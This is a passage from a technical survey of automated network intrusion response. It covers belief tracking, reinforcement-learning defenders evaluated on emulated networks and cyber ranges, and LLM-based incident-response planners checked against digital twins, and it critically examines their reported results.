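The trial tested belief tracking directly, because the researchers could compare the estimator's output with the labeled true state. On a live server, the estimator tracked a real attack through most of its steps, handled a changed exploit and ignored isolated false alarms, even though its assumptions held only approximately.

The trial provides no such evidence about optimal response, because the controller never used an optimal policy. Its hand-set rule also does not fit the researchers' own costs. In the model, neither calling for recovery nor waiting affects the attack, so the choice between them depends only on immediate cost. A false call and a missed one both cost 1,000 points, so calling has a lower expected cost than waiting only when the probability of failure is about 50 percent or more, yet the rule can call for recovery when that probability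 is little more than 10 percent.

Suppose the estimated probability is 20 percent for failure and 80 percent for installation. Calling for recovery then carries an average penalty of 800 points, compared with 280 for waiting. A real recovery would end the attack, which could justify calling for it earlier, but the model does not include that benefit.

Measuring how much an optimal policy improves on a simple rule requires running both with the same estimator. Kreidl describes a preliminary comparison of this kind from 2010, which used a three-state POMDP small enough for a standard algorithm to solve. It examined how much performance declines as the sensors become less reliable, and how far two common rule-based policies fall short of the optimal one. The comparison was a simulation and did not involve the trial's web server or worm.

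## Laboratory trials on emulated networks: do policies survive contact with real software?

Kreidl and Frazier set their response rule by hand, but researchers now usually let a program learn one. They measure alerts or traffic on an emulated network, fit a model to the measurements and train a policy in a simulator based on that model. They then test the policy on the emulated network, where real software determines whether a response works.

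Hammar notes that an attack or a reconfiguration can take several minutes on an emulated network but milliseconds in a simulation. However, a policy can become much less effective when it is moved out of the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an early test in which policies from the CybORG simulator succeeded only 66 percent of the time on the matching emulator. Hicks and colleagues report that a British defense program moved an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware with some success, but only after a great deal of engineering.

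Hicks and colleagues distinguish two sources of such losses. The virtualization gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one. The modeling gap comes from the designer's choice of readings, responses, time steps and rewards. Running real software narrows the virtualization gap, but a badly chosen reward is just as bad on an emulated network as in a simulator.

### From log lines to a policy

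Hammar's CSLE platform automates most of the method. One of its examples is the stopping problem from the section on hidden attacks, which takes these steps:

1. The researcher describes the network in a configuration file, here 31 machines, some with weak passwords or known software flaws.
2. CSLE builds the network from containers, which are lightweight substitutes for virtual machines, and links them with realistic delays and packet losses. Client programs arrive at random and use the services.
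3. Scripted attacks run while monitoring programs record alerts and logins.
4. The researcher fits the observation model. Hammar used 21,000 intervals of 30 seconds, about a week of data, and counted how often each reading occurred with and without an intrusion.
5. A learning program practices in a simulator that draws its readings from those frequencies.
6. The learned policy defends the emulated network.
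7. If the results are good enough, the operator deploys the policy. If not, the researcher collects more data and repeats the process.

Hammar has not taken the last step, for safety and operational reasons.

Hammar also traces a single reading through the system. When an attacker guesses passwords for remote logins to a server, the server logs the failed attempts and the Snort IDS raises alerts. At the end of the interval, CSLE reduces the log entries and alerts to three counts, such as one severe alert, nine warnings and four login events, and the defender uses them to update its belief. The log also contains the address the attempts came from, but this policy cannot use it.

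Across CSLE's examples, the learned policies did slightly worse on the emulated networks than in simulation, but much better than static rules. One such rule blocked traffic once the estimated probability of an intrusion passed 75 percent.

Hammar also tested the effect of giving the simulator the wrong probability that an intrusion begins at each step. The probability on the emulated network was 0.01. Using other values in the simulator noticeably changed the scores there, but the resulting policies did almost equally well on the emulated network. This fits the earlier calculation that a tenfold error in the start probability shifts the response by only about one alert.

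The theory offers much less reassurance. Hammar proves that a policy's expected total reward in the model differs from the true one by at most

αγβ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where β is the largest reward or loss in a single step, γ is the discount factor, and α is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any state and pair of actions. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the bound is 99β. No policy can earn more than 100β anyway, so the bound says almost nothing here.

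The experiment varied only the start probability, and the tests used the same kinds of scripted attacks and simulated clients that had supplied the data. These tests can reveal that a model leaves out network delays, but not that real intruders set off different alerts than the scripted attacks do.

### Two hours on the Crate range

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested learned defenders against an attacker that was not used in training. They ran the tests in Crate, a cyber range (a practice network for security exercises) operated by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network has 37 virtual machines in four subnets and imitates an organization that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary data. Programs simulate staff by exchanging emails, opening files and logging in to other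 machines.

The attacker is Lore, an automated tool that chooses its own actions. It has two hours, about as long as it needs to reach its goals when nobody defends the network. In its "guided" setting, it targets only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it picks targets more randomly and can use more techniques.

Every 30 seconds, the defender receives any new alerts and can shut down one machine or cut it off from the other subnets. Each machine has ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender's penalty for a compromised machine is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that is off is its availability rating, and the penalty for an isolated one is half of that. For an office computer, these penalties are 7, 5 and 2.5.

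Crate was too slow for training, so the researchers built a simulator, which Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) describe in *The MAL Simulator*. They used it to train two agents for two million steps each on 30 variants of the network. Training took about two hours for both, whereas two million steps on Crate would take almost two years. One agent trained with perfect alerts and the other with noisy ones. In the noisy version, every observable attack technique had a 1 percent chance at each step of triggering a false alarm or, if the attacker had used it, of going undetected.

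Nyberg and colleagues compared these agents on the range with a defender that did nothing and a fixed rule that acted against any machine named in an alert. They collected 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job using a dashboard and a web form, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one. These are the average costs:

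| Attacker | Defender | Attack losses | Response costs | Total | Total without simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 11,020 |
| Exploratory | Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 11,586 |
| Exploratory | Agent, perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 12,422 |
| Exploratory | Agent, noisy alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 7,779 |
| Exploratory | People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | not tested |
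| Guided | Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 2,904 |
| Guided | Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 4,721 |
| Guided | Agent, perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 6,307 |
| Guided | Agent, noisy alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,214 |
| Guided | People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | not tested |

The agent trained with noisy alerts beat the fixed rule in all four conditions. The agent trained with perfect alerts used the same learning method but lost to the fixed rule in all four, so the first agent's advantage came from practicing with false alarms rather than from learning itself.

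All the active defenders reduced the attack losses. They differed mainly in how often they disrupted the network unnecessarily. The people were much better at recognizing false alarms, so their response costs were only a fifth of the better agent's.

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing resulted in a lower cost than any automated defense and about the same cost as human defense. One of the three human defenders did better than doing nothing, with a cost of 2,372, and the other two did worse, with 2,999 and 3,497. Lore compromised few valuable machines in this setting, so most responses added more cost than they prevented. With users present, attack losses would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily for the better agent to be worth using.

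Against the exploratory attacker, that agent's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745. With about eight episodes per condition, assuming they were spread evenly, chance could easily explain its lead of 2,278 over doing nothing. Its lead over the fixed rule against the guided attacker is much less likely to be due to chance.

The ranking was different in the simulator, where, with noisy alerts, doing nothing led to losses of about 81,000, compared with 60,000 to 62,500 for the other three defenders. The simulated attackers chose targets at random or searched the network systematically, without looking for a short route to one server. Shutting machines down early helps against an attacker who will eventually reach them all, but not against one who wants only the payroll server.

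False alarms were also more frequent on the range, where the rate averaged 3.3 percent with users and 1.7 percent without them, compared with 1 percent in training. They were concentrated on certain techniques and on the users' machines, whereas the simulator spread them evenly.

The range also exposed faults that the simulator could not have shown. The first version of the isolation command cut off a machine's alerts along with its other traffic, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. The simulated users switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. Lore malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers credited its poor results to the defenders. They noticed the malfunction only when they compared those defenders with one that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended run.

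### Why a new machine need not mean new training

Many learned defenders take a fixed-length list of numbers as input, in which, say, the twelfth number always refers to the twelfth machine. If someone adds a machine, the list no longer fits the neural network, and the defender has to train again.

Nyberg and colleagues use a relational model instead. Its input is a database of facts, such as "this machine belongs to that subnet" or "an alert suggests an attempt to change data on this machine". A graph neural network turns each object into a set of numbers based on its type and the facts about it. Over four rounds, the network combines each object's numbers with those of the objects it is linked to, and then scores the possible responses for each object.

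The calculation is the same for every object of a given type, so two office computers differ only in their links and alerts. Adding a thirty-eighth machine therefore adds facts to the database but requires no new weights in the neural network.

The agents had trained on parts of the network and could defend all of it without retraining. Removing some of three selected machines before an episode made no significant difference. However, none of the three was on the guided attacker's route, and no machine joined the network during an episode. A new type of machine or attack would require changes to the modeling language, and probably new training.

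The database records that an alert occurred, but it does not replace a belief about whether the machine is compromised, because it contains no probability that falls when the machine triggers no more alerts. Unless the defender disables the machine, a false alarm from the first minute is still part of the input two hours later.

### A water plant and its packet counts

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) keeps the belief and applies it to operational technology (OT), the computers that control industrial processes. The emulated plant has two water tanks, a controller for each, and three supervisory machines that operate the controllers. The attacker starts in the office network and must find a supervisory machine, scan it, break in and learn how it controls the tanks before tampering with them.

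The defender can reset one machine, one tank process or everything. The penalty is 2 for resetting a machine and 3 for resetting a process. A compromised machine adds a penalty of 1.5 per step, or 3.5 once the attacker has learned how the machine works, and a corrupted tank adds 10.

The sensors count packets between parts of the network. Le and Stadler collected 40,000 readings over 14 days, one every 30 seconds. Their model has 7,500 states and seven responses, so a full observation model would need a separate distribution for each of the 52,500 combinations. At about 2,000 readings per combination, collecting the data would take roughly a century.

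They therefore assumed that a reading depends only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. In this model, a corrupted tank produces the same traffic as a healthy one if the attacker is idle, so the defender has to remember earlier signs of tampering. The model also ignores how the defender's own resets affect traffic, although a reset changes a machine's address and forces other machines to learn the new one.

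Their defender, BF-PPO, tracks the state with a particle filter of 500 particles. For each machine and tank, the neural network receives the share of particles in each condition, so the policy can take uncertainty into account. In the CAGE 2 version, the network received one randomly chosen particle.

Le and Stadler tested BF-PPO against three attacker strategies. The opportunistic attacker takes the shortest path to a tank, the explorative one first studies the plant, and the adaptive one avoids components that the defender has recently reset. Each test ran for 20 episodes of 50 minutes. Against all three attackers, BF-PPO had lower costs on the emulated plant than policies that used only the latest reading or the latest four, and its costs came close to those of a policy that sees the true state. Le and Stadler present the costs in charts without printed values. BF-PPO's results differed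 between simulation and emulation, which they attribute to the model's approximations.

BF-PPO also beat a threshold rule in simulation, but that rule was a weak baseline. It resets a machine when the expected cost of leaving it alone for one step exceeds a threshold based on the cost of a reset. If the threshold equals the reset cost, the rule leaves a machine alone even when it is known to be compromised, because waiting one step costs 1.5 and a reset costs 2, although waiting two steps would cost 3.

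### Learning on the emulated network itself

Du and Kiekintveld use an emulated company network instead of a hand-built simulator. The network has eight machines, including two public web servers and a database. The defender receives readings every five seconds and can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, plant a decoy or wait. An episode lasts about eight minutes.

FOE-Dreamer learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next reading and reward. Training repeats this cycle for three days:

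1. Eight copies of the emulated network each run one episode with the current policy.
2. The program updates the world model using all the recorded episodes.
3. The policy practices on sequences that the world model generates.

Three days is enough time for at most about 4,100 episodes, or 415,000 steps, on real software. Each Crate agent took five times as many steps in its simulator.

The world model has separate parts for what the defender can change, what users are doing and how the attacker has recently behaved. If alerts rise just as a user logs in and the defender isolates a machine, a model without this division can easily attribute the rise to the wrong cause. The division assumes that users act independently of the defender, but Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that this is wrong when an isolation or reboot ends a user's session.

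They used two scripted attackers. The avoidant one leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, and the enticed one carries on if the target seems valuable. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Defender | Loss, avoidant attacker | Loss, enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 178 | 285 |
| Acts at random | 152 | 242 |
| Expert-style fixed rule | 138 | 88 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
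| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| Undivided world model, no attacker model | 78 | 58 |
| Undivided world model with attacker model | 62 | 48 |
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |

IQN and Rainbow are standard RL methods that learn without a world model. FOE-Dreamer's losses were at most half of theirs, but unlike them, it was given a record of the attacker's true actions and targets during training, which it used to learn to predict them. The undivided model with no attacker model, which did not use that record, achieved a little under half of the improvement over Rainbow. Real intruders don't provide such records, so an organization would have to train on staged attacks.

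The policy still had some faults. While the attacker's identity was uncertain, the policy sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine, which disrupted users for no benefit.

### When a response outlasts its time step

The usual assumption that responses take effect at once did not always hold on Du and Kiekintveld's network. Isolating a machine took less than a second, but rebooting one took two to six seconds, so the next reading could arrive before the reboot had finished. Restoring all eight machines between episodes took 35 to 90 seconds, or seven to 18 time steps.

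Suppose the defender uses the detector from the earlier examples, with an attack probability of 0.01 per step and a response threshold of 85 percent. The defender orders a reset and sets its belief to zero, but the reset takes three steps, and the machine raises an alert in each. The belief climbs to 11, 61 and then 95 percent, so the defender orders a second reset just as the first one finishes.

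A related problem is that if the benefit of a reset appears three steps later, a learning agent may credit that benefit to whatever it did in between. Hicks and colleagues add that discounting usually assumes every step lasts equally long.

One remedy is to include unfinished responses in the state. If a reset took three steps in Le and Stadler's plant, each supervisory machine would need two extra conditions, "resetting, two steps left" and "resetting, one step left", and the number of combinations for the three machines would rise from 125 to 343. Another remedy is to advance the model from event to event instead of in fixed steps. Hicks and colleagues cite one such system, R3ACE, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

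Responses can also fail. On the Crate range, some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the software recorded every command as successful and removed the targeted machine from the agent's database. Nyberg and colleagues suggest getting confirmation from the machine, though this is difficult when the command is to switch it off.

FOE-Dreamer has an advantage here because it was trained with real delays. Its policy learned to choose isolation over a reboot when either would work.

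### How the three trials differ

| | Crate | Water plant | FOE-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Length of an episode | 2 hours | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Training | 2 million simulated steps | 5 million simulated steps | up to 415,000 steps on the emulated network |
| Responses in training | immediate | immediate | real delays |
| Changes to the network in tests | some machines removed | none | none |
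| Attacker in tests | new to the agents | same strategies as in training | same scripts as in training |

The Crate agents had the least impressive results, but they also faced the hardest test, because they had not trained against the attacker, Lore. The other two trials show how well a policy performs when its designer has correctly anticipated the attacker. Le and Stadler write that their model is valid only for the system and attack types they studied, and Du and Kiekintveld make no claim about unfamiliar or learning attackers.

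None of the attackers in these tests learned from the defense. Even the adaptive one at the water plant followed a fixed rule. Nyberg and colleagues did train an attacker with RL in their simulator, and all the defenders performed significantly worse against it. This attacker favored exploiting software flaws, which was quicker and had fewer observable steps than guessing passwords.

### What an emulated network still lacks

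The users in all these trials are programs, so they don't call the help desk, move their work to a private laptop or persuade an administrator to reverse a response. The simulated staff on the Crate range did switch their machines back on, much as real staff might, and the researchers had to stop them to continue the experiment.

The attackers are also programs, and the researchers knew them well. Nyberg and colleagues studied a week of data that included activity from Lore, the attacking program, before deciding which alerts indicated which attack techniques. A human intruder might use a technique that triggers none of those alerts.

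These trials measure losses in points. On the Crate range, an outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5, and no real salaries were affected when the payroll server went down. The five human operators had nothing at stake either, and they had a single task for two hours, whereas security staff may watch for months without seeing a serious attack.

Every Crate episode included an attack, so the results don't show how many points the agents would lose to false alarms on a quiet network. Suppose the better agent lost 400 points to false alarms in each quiet two-hour period, less than a tenth of its response costs against the guided attacker. It saved an average of 2,278 points against the exploratory attacker, so it would be worth using only if such an attack were under way in at least 15 percent of all two-hour periods, or nearly twice a day.

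## Experiments with language models that plan responses

The learned defenders in the last section chose from a short list of responses, and most of them received the logs only as numbers that left out details such as the attacker's address. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can read the log line itself and write a firewall rule that blocks that address.

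Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, give two more reasons for using a language model. First, planners and reinforcement learning agents need an accurate simulator, which few organizations have, and simulators include few actions. CAGE 2, for example, covers only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. Second, experts have to keep response playbooks current, and many playbook instructions are too vague to carry out.

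LLMs also make a new kind of mistake, which researchers call a hallucinated, or invented, action. For example, an LLM may propose a patch for a flaw the server does not have, and the proposal will read just like a useful one.

### Recovery as a hidden state

The new planners still treat response as a POMDP, but with a different state. In most of the earlier models, the state recorded how far the attacker had got. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, record how far the recovery has got, with six yes-or-no entries:

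- containment: the attack can no longer spread
- assessment: the defender knows its scope and severity
- preservation: the evidence is safe
- eviction: the attacker has lost all access
- hardening: the same attack would not work again
- restoration: services and users are back

These entries give 64 possible states. The defender has to infer the current one from logs and alerts, since it can't be certain, for example, that it has found every backdoor. An action is any piece of text that describes a response. Its cost, c(s, a), is the time it takes, and the aim is to minimize the total until all six entries are "yes":

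J = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)

The LLM proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so no expert has to list the actions or set the transition probabilities. The designers still supply much of the strategy, because their instructions give the LLM the six stages in their ideal order and let it choose only how to carry them out.

The formula also has no term for disruption, although the LLM is instructed to keep it low. The instructions state that an entry can change from "no" to "yes" but never back, so the entries cannot represent an intruder who returns through a second backdoor after the eviction.

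### How the in-context agent works

Gao, Hammar and Li built their agent, published in February 2026, on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They trained it further on 50,000 examples of incidents. It then handles an incident as follows:

1. It reads the logs and guesses the attacker's tactics. To check a guess, it predicts which alerts those tactics would cause and compares them with the log.
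2. It estimates the six entries of the recovery state.
3. It proposes three possible next actions.
4. For each one, it predicts the next recovery state and the next alerts. It then simulates three complete recoveries that begin with that action, and averages their costs.
5. It carries out the action with the lowest average cost.
6. It compares the new alerts with its prediction. If they differ markedly, it asks a larger model, GPT-5.2, to suggest different tactics, and plans again.

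The fourth step is rollout, the short simulated lookahead described in the section on hidden attacks, but with the LLM as the simulator. "In-context" refers to the last step, in which the agent adapts by changing the text it works from, without retraining.

In one test incident, ransomware on a Windows XP server is contacting an outside address. The reference response is to disconnect the server and block the address, search the network's traffic for other infected machines, copy the disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade the operating system, and restore the data from a backup. Few of the simulators in earlier sections could represent more than two or three of these steps.

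The agent predicted the recovery state more accurately than it predicted alerts. On 17,600 examples not used in training, it got all six entries of the recovery state right 98 percent of the time. Its alert predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attack tactics, but only 0.57 for normal activity. Gao and colleagues explain that alerts in normal operation are false alarms and follow no pattern. But a successful response should return the network to normal activity, so the alert predictions may be least reliable when they are needed to check whether the response worked.

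### What "23 percent faster" measures

Gao and colleagues report that their agent's recovery was up to 23 percent faster than that of three much larger general-purpose models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They counted each action as one unit of time, regardless of how long it would take in practice, and counted an action as two units if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous. A plan that never reached full recovery scored 20.

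Failure rates were similar for all the models, so the gain came mainly from shorter plans with fewer wasted steps. This improvement is useful, but the agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a plan of five actions, and ransomware can encrypt a system in less time.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. GPT-5.2 was both the judge and part of the agent being judged. It was also newer than all three baselines but was not tested as a baseline itself. A fairer test would have used a different judge and included GPT-5.2 as a baseline.

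The incidents came from four public collections of logs, recorded between 2014 and 2024, that cover malware, denial of service, web attacks and multi-stage intrusions. The logs come with attack labels but no responses. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) used the same four collections for their own tests in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, and wrote the reference plans by hand using the recorded timelines and standard procedures. A high score therefore means a plan resembles what these researchers would have done.

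Recovery took much longer without the extra training or the simulated lookahead, but removing the adaptation to new alerts made little difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that their test plans were too short for adaptation to matter. The use of recorded logs may also have contributed, since a log can't contain the alerts that would have followed a response that was never carried out.

### Bounding the rate of invented actions

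The 2025 method by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu uses the same six entries and a similar lookahead, and comes with two mathematical results about invented actions. They define an invented action as one that leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. (Their 2026 paper also counts actions that make it longer.)

The first result concerns the choice among the candidates. If at least one of them is useful, and the LLM runs enough simulations, it will pick a useful one whenever

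δ > 2η · J_max · (Ĵ_max + 1)

- δ is the smallest saving in recovery time that any useful action brings.
- η is the largest total error in the LLM's probabilities for the next recovery state, on a scale from 0 to 2.
- J_max is the longest expected recovery from any state, and Ĵ_max is the LLM's own estimate of it.

This condition is strict. If each of the six stages takes one action, δ is 1 and both recovery times are 6, so η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. When the true outcome is certain, a model that predicts the next state correctly 98 percent of the time has an average error of 0.04, more than three times this limit.

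The second result covers the case in which every candidate is invented. Let h be the true rate of invented actions and h̄ the rate in a sample of L actions that someone has checked. Then

P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Hammar and colleagues checked 30 actions and required 99 percent confidence, which makes the margin of error ε about 0.28. Even if none of the 30 had been invented, the true rate of invented actions could be as high as 28 percent. At that rate, the chance that three candidates are all invented would be 0.28³, or about 2 percent.

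Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the candidates fail independently, but the same model generates them all from the same log. Suppose one incident in ten is of a kind that the LLM always misreads, so that every action it proposes is invented. The rate of invented actions then stays at 10 percent however many candidates the LLM generates, whereas the formula gives 0.1 percent for three. Dependent alerts cause the same problem when sensor readings are combined.

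In the experiment, the measured rate stayed below the bound, but it fell roughly linearly as the number of candidates grew, while the bound falls exponentially. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the first result's conditions did not fully hold, and note that they ran only three simulations per candidate. Shared misreadings would have a similar effect.

### Declining to act

Their 2026 method lets the system abstain. The LLM predicts the remaining recovery time Tᵢ for each of N candidates, and the system measures how well the predictions agree:

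λ = exp( −(β/N) · Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)² )

Here T̄ is the average prediction and β sets how heavily disagreement counts. The system acts only if λ is above a threshold. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9, β = 0.9 and three candidates. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 actions give a λ of 0.82, so the system abstains. It then gets feedback on its preferred action from an expert or a test on a copy of the network, and tries again.

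To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 cases in which the LLM chose an invented action. The threshold guarantees that a new invented action has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, provided the new case is independent of the 100 and comes from the same distribution. An attack unlike any in the collection doesn't come from that distribution, and if the LLM is consistently wrong about such an attack, its answers will still agree with one another.

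The share of executed actions that are invented can differ from the 5 percent. If half of all proposals were invented and half of the useful ones passed the filter, up to 9 percent of executed actions would be invented. As with Axelsson's alerts, this share depends on the base rate.

In the tests, 2 percent of the system's actions were invented when it could abstain, compared with 6 percent when it could not. It asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Its plans averaged 12.0 actions, compared with 13.5 for the 2025 method and 16.2 for the best general-purpose model. The 2025 paper still advises having a person check most actions before they are carried out, which gives up much of the speed automation is meant to provide.

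### Testing commands on a copy of the network

Two systems from August 2026 test proposed actions on a digital twin, a working replica of the network. Both use an abstract model of the whole network to choose which machine to recover first, and an LLM to plan how to recover it.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* uses an LLM and a digital twin to plan responses for a network of five servers. The LLM first guesses the attacker's techniques ten times and keeps those that appear in more than half of the guesses. The system then tries these techniques repeatedly between machines in the twin and uses the success rates as the probabilities in an attack graph. Designers of earlier attack graphs had to estimate these probabilities, but the measured ones still depend on whether the LLM guessed the techniques correctly.

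A rollout planner uses the graph to compare different orders of recovery. For the machine at the top of the list, the LLM proposes actions and the twin runs them. Each action's penalty is the number of seconds it took, or infinity if it couldn't run.

Such checking is needed because many proposed actions fail. An AI judge with access to the reference actions rated 128 of 150 proposed actions as advancing the recovery as much as the reference action did. If each action in a six-action plan had that 85 percent chance of success, only 39 percent of plans would contain no failure.

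The full system recovered the network in about 90 percent of runs across three attack scenarios. The best general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75 percent. Two earlier LLM planners, which the paper uses to show the effect of removing parts of the system, reached 50 to 65 percent. One of them, the 2025 method by Hammar and colleagues, has the lookahead but no twin. Without the twin, its small specialized model did worse than a large general-purpose one.

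*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a larger replica, with about 33 components, and also tests the LLM's account of the attack. The replica replays the attack that the LLM inferred. If the affected machines, alerts or privileges differ from those in the real incident, the LLM can revise its account once. Later, a second LLM turns each recovery action into commands. The system checks that the files and services in the commands exist, then runs the commands to see whether they have the intended effect.

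| Attack scenario | Successful recoveries, full system | Successful recoveries, GPT-5.5 | Planning time, full system | Planning time, GPT-5.5 | Execution time, full system | Execution time, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 29 min | 44 s | 67 s |
| Experienced | 88% | 66% | 103 min | 71 min | 138 s | 143 s |
| Expert | 86% | 59% | 107 min | 77 min | 144 s | 149 s |

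In the novice scenario, the full system saved 23 seconds of execution but took 51 more minutes to plan. The five-server study reports execution 15 percent faster than with the general-purpose models, but this figure also excludes the time for planning and checking. Such a system can help with a recovery that would otherwise take days, but it is too slow to stop a worm that installs itself within a minute.

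The success rates also depend on the twin being a perfect copy. In the five-server study, the researchers scored the plans on the same twin that checked the commands. Gao, Chen and Li count a recovery as successful only if its commands pass the twin's checks. Neither study measures what happens when the real server runs a different software version or has a file the twin lacks. The planners with hand-built models had the same advantage, though a twin that runs real software catches many errors an abstract model can't.

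### Are the beliefs calibrated?

In the earlier POMDPs, the belief came from measured error rates and Bayes' rule. The August systems ask the LLM for the state several times and use the frequencies of its answers as the belief. If 58 percent of the answers call a server safe, the belief that it is safe is 58 percent. That number measures the LLM's consistency. It is a proper probability only if about 58 percent of the servers that get this value are safe, and checking that would take many incidents.

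The five-server study reports the LLM's beliefs for only three cases. In one, the attacker had compromised three servers and probed the other two. The LLM gave each of those two a 58 percent chance of being safe, so the planner had to treat two healthy servers as having a nearly even chance of being compromised. In another case, the LLM gave a compromised server a 26 percent chance of being safe.

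The replay in the larger twin made the LLM's account of the attack more accurate, but many errors remained. In the novice scenario, its guesses included each attack step 60 percent of the time on average, up from 50 percent. In the experienced scenario, the average rose from 76 to 87 percent, mostly because the LLM noticed one technique for gaining administrator rights much more often. It had already identified every step of the expert attack before the replay.

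Recovery succeeded most often in the novice scenario, where the LLM understood the attack least. Perhaps a defender can clean a machine without knowing exactly how the attacker got in. But the success measure might also exclude compromised machines that the LLM never listed, and the paper does not report how many the plans missed. Gao and colleagues did not run their system without the twin, so these before-and-after scores are the only measure of the twin's contribution in their experiments.

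### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model* also compares its method with PPO on CAGE 2 and one other simulated intrusion. The two methods had similar recovery times and failure rates. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, and the LLM needed none. The researchers left out CAGE 2's decoys and counted recovery steps instead of the usual penalties, so these results don't show how the LLM would rank on the leaderboard.

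RL clearly outperformed an LLM in an earlier test. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested teams of five defenders in CAGE 4. The RL team lost 493 points on average, while a team running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, lost 2,547 and took 104 times as long. The LLM sometimes attributed a teammate's warning to the wrong sender. It also took "remove" to mean disconnecting a machine, rather than deleting malicious processes, until the researchers defined each action. The researchers note that the test favored RL, because they never told the LLM how the simulator kept score, and their instructions may have discouraged it from restoring machines.

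Larger models have since reversed the ranking in at least one simulator. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, split the defense on Cyberwheel between a planner that picks a subnet and an executor that acts within it. They trained new RL agents for each network size but used the LLMs unchanged. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker spread to another machine:

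| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL for both | 5.3 | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama 70B plans, RL executes | 7.2 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 70B for both | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Trendyol 70B, a security model, for both | 1.3 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3B for both | 10.6 | 17.9 | 17.0 |

The largest gain came from letting the LLM choose the individual responses. On the largest network, three different LLM planners paired with the RL executor produced identical scores, which suggests that the planners' choice of subnet had little effect on the executor's actions.

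The result covers one scripted attacker, one random seed and three responses: plant a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. It did not test an LLM's ability to write new commands. The RL agents were also trained with a reward that penalizes isolating a healthy machine, while the published scores measure only the attacker's success. A defender that isolated machines freely would score very well. Doppalapudi and colleagues give no figures for disruption, so the RL agents may have lost partly because they were trained for a different goal.

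### From recorded logs to live attackers

A recorded attack, like the replayed worm in the 2004 trial, can't react to the defense, and its log contains only what the sensors detected. *SecRespond* (2026) gives the LLM the full disk of a compromised cloud machine as well as the alerts. None of the 23 leading models tested found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. They dealt reliably with problems that an alert had identified, but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had raised no alert, a weakness that tests supplying only logs and alerts can't reveal.

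A correct diagnosis does not ensure a correct repair. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for repairing live applications after ordinary faults, cites a study by Qi and colleagues in which the recovery action was invalid for 40 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested LLM defenders against an LLM attacker on running networks. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell such tools. On two networks, with six and 30 machines, the attacker reached every target when nobody defended and none against the best arrangement of defenders. On a simulated company network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent. The defenders achieved part of this success by closing weaknesses before the attacker reached them.

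A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than Claude did and removed malware that Claude had left in place. But it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the network. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as when there was no defender.

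## Data from real attacks and from automated response in use

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers decided who attacked, when and how fast. Records of real intrusions give some idea of whether those choices were realistic. The records are incomplete, but they are relevant to several of the assumptions listed in the first section. A few commercial products already isolate machines without human approval.

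### How long intrusions take

In clock time, the Markov property holds if the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution, which makes the attack memoryless.

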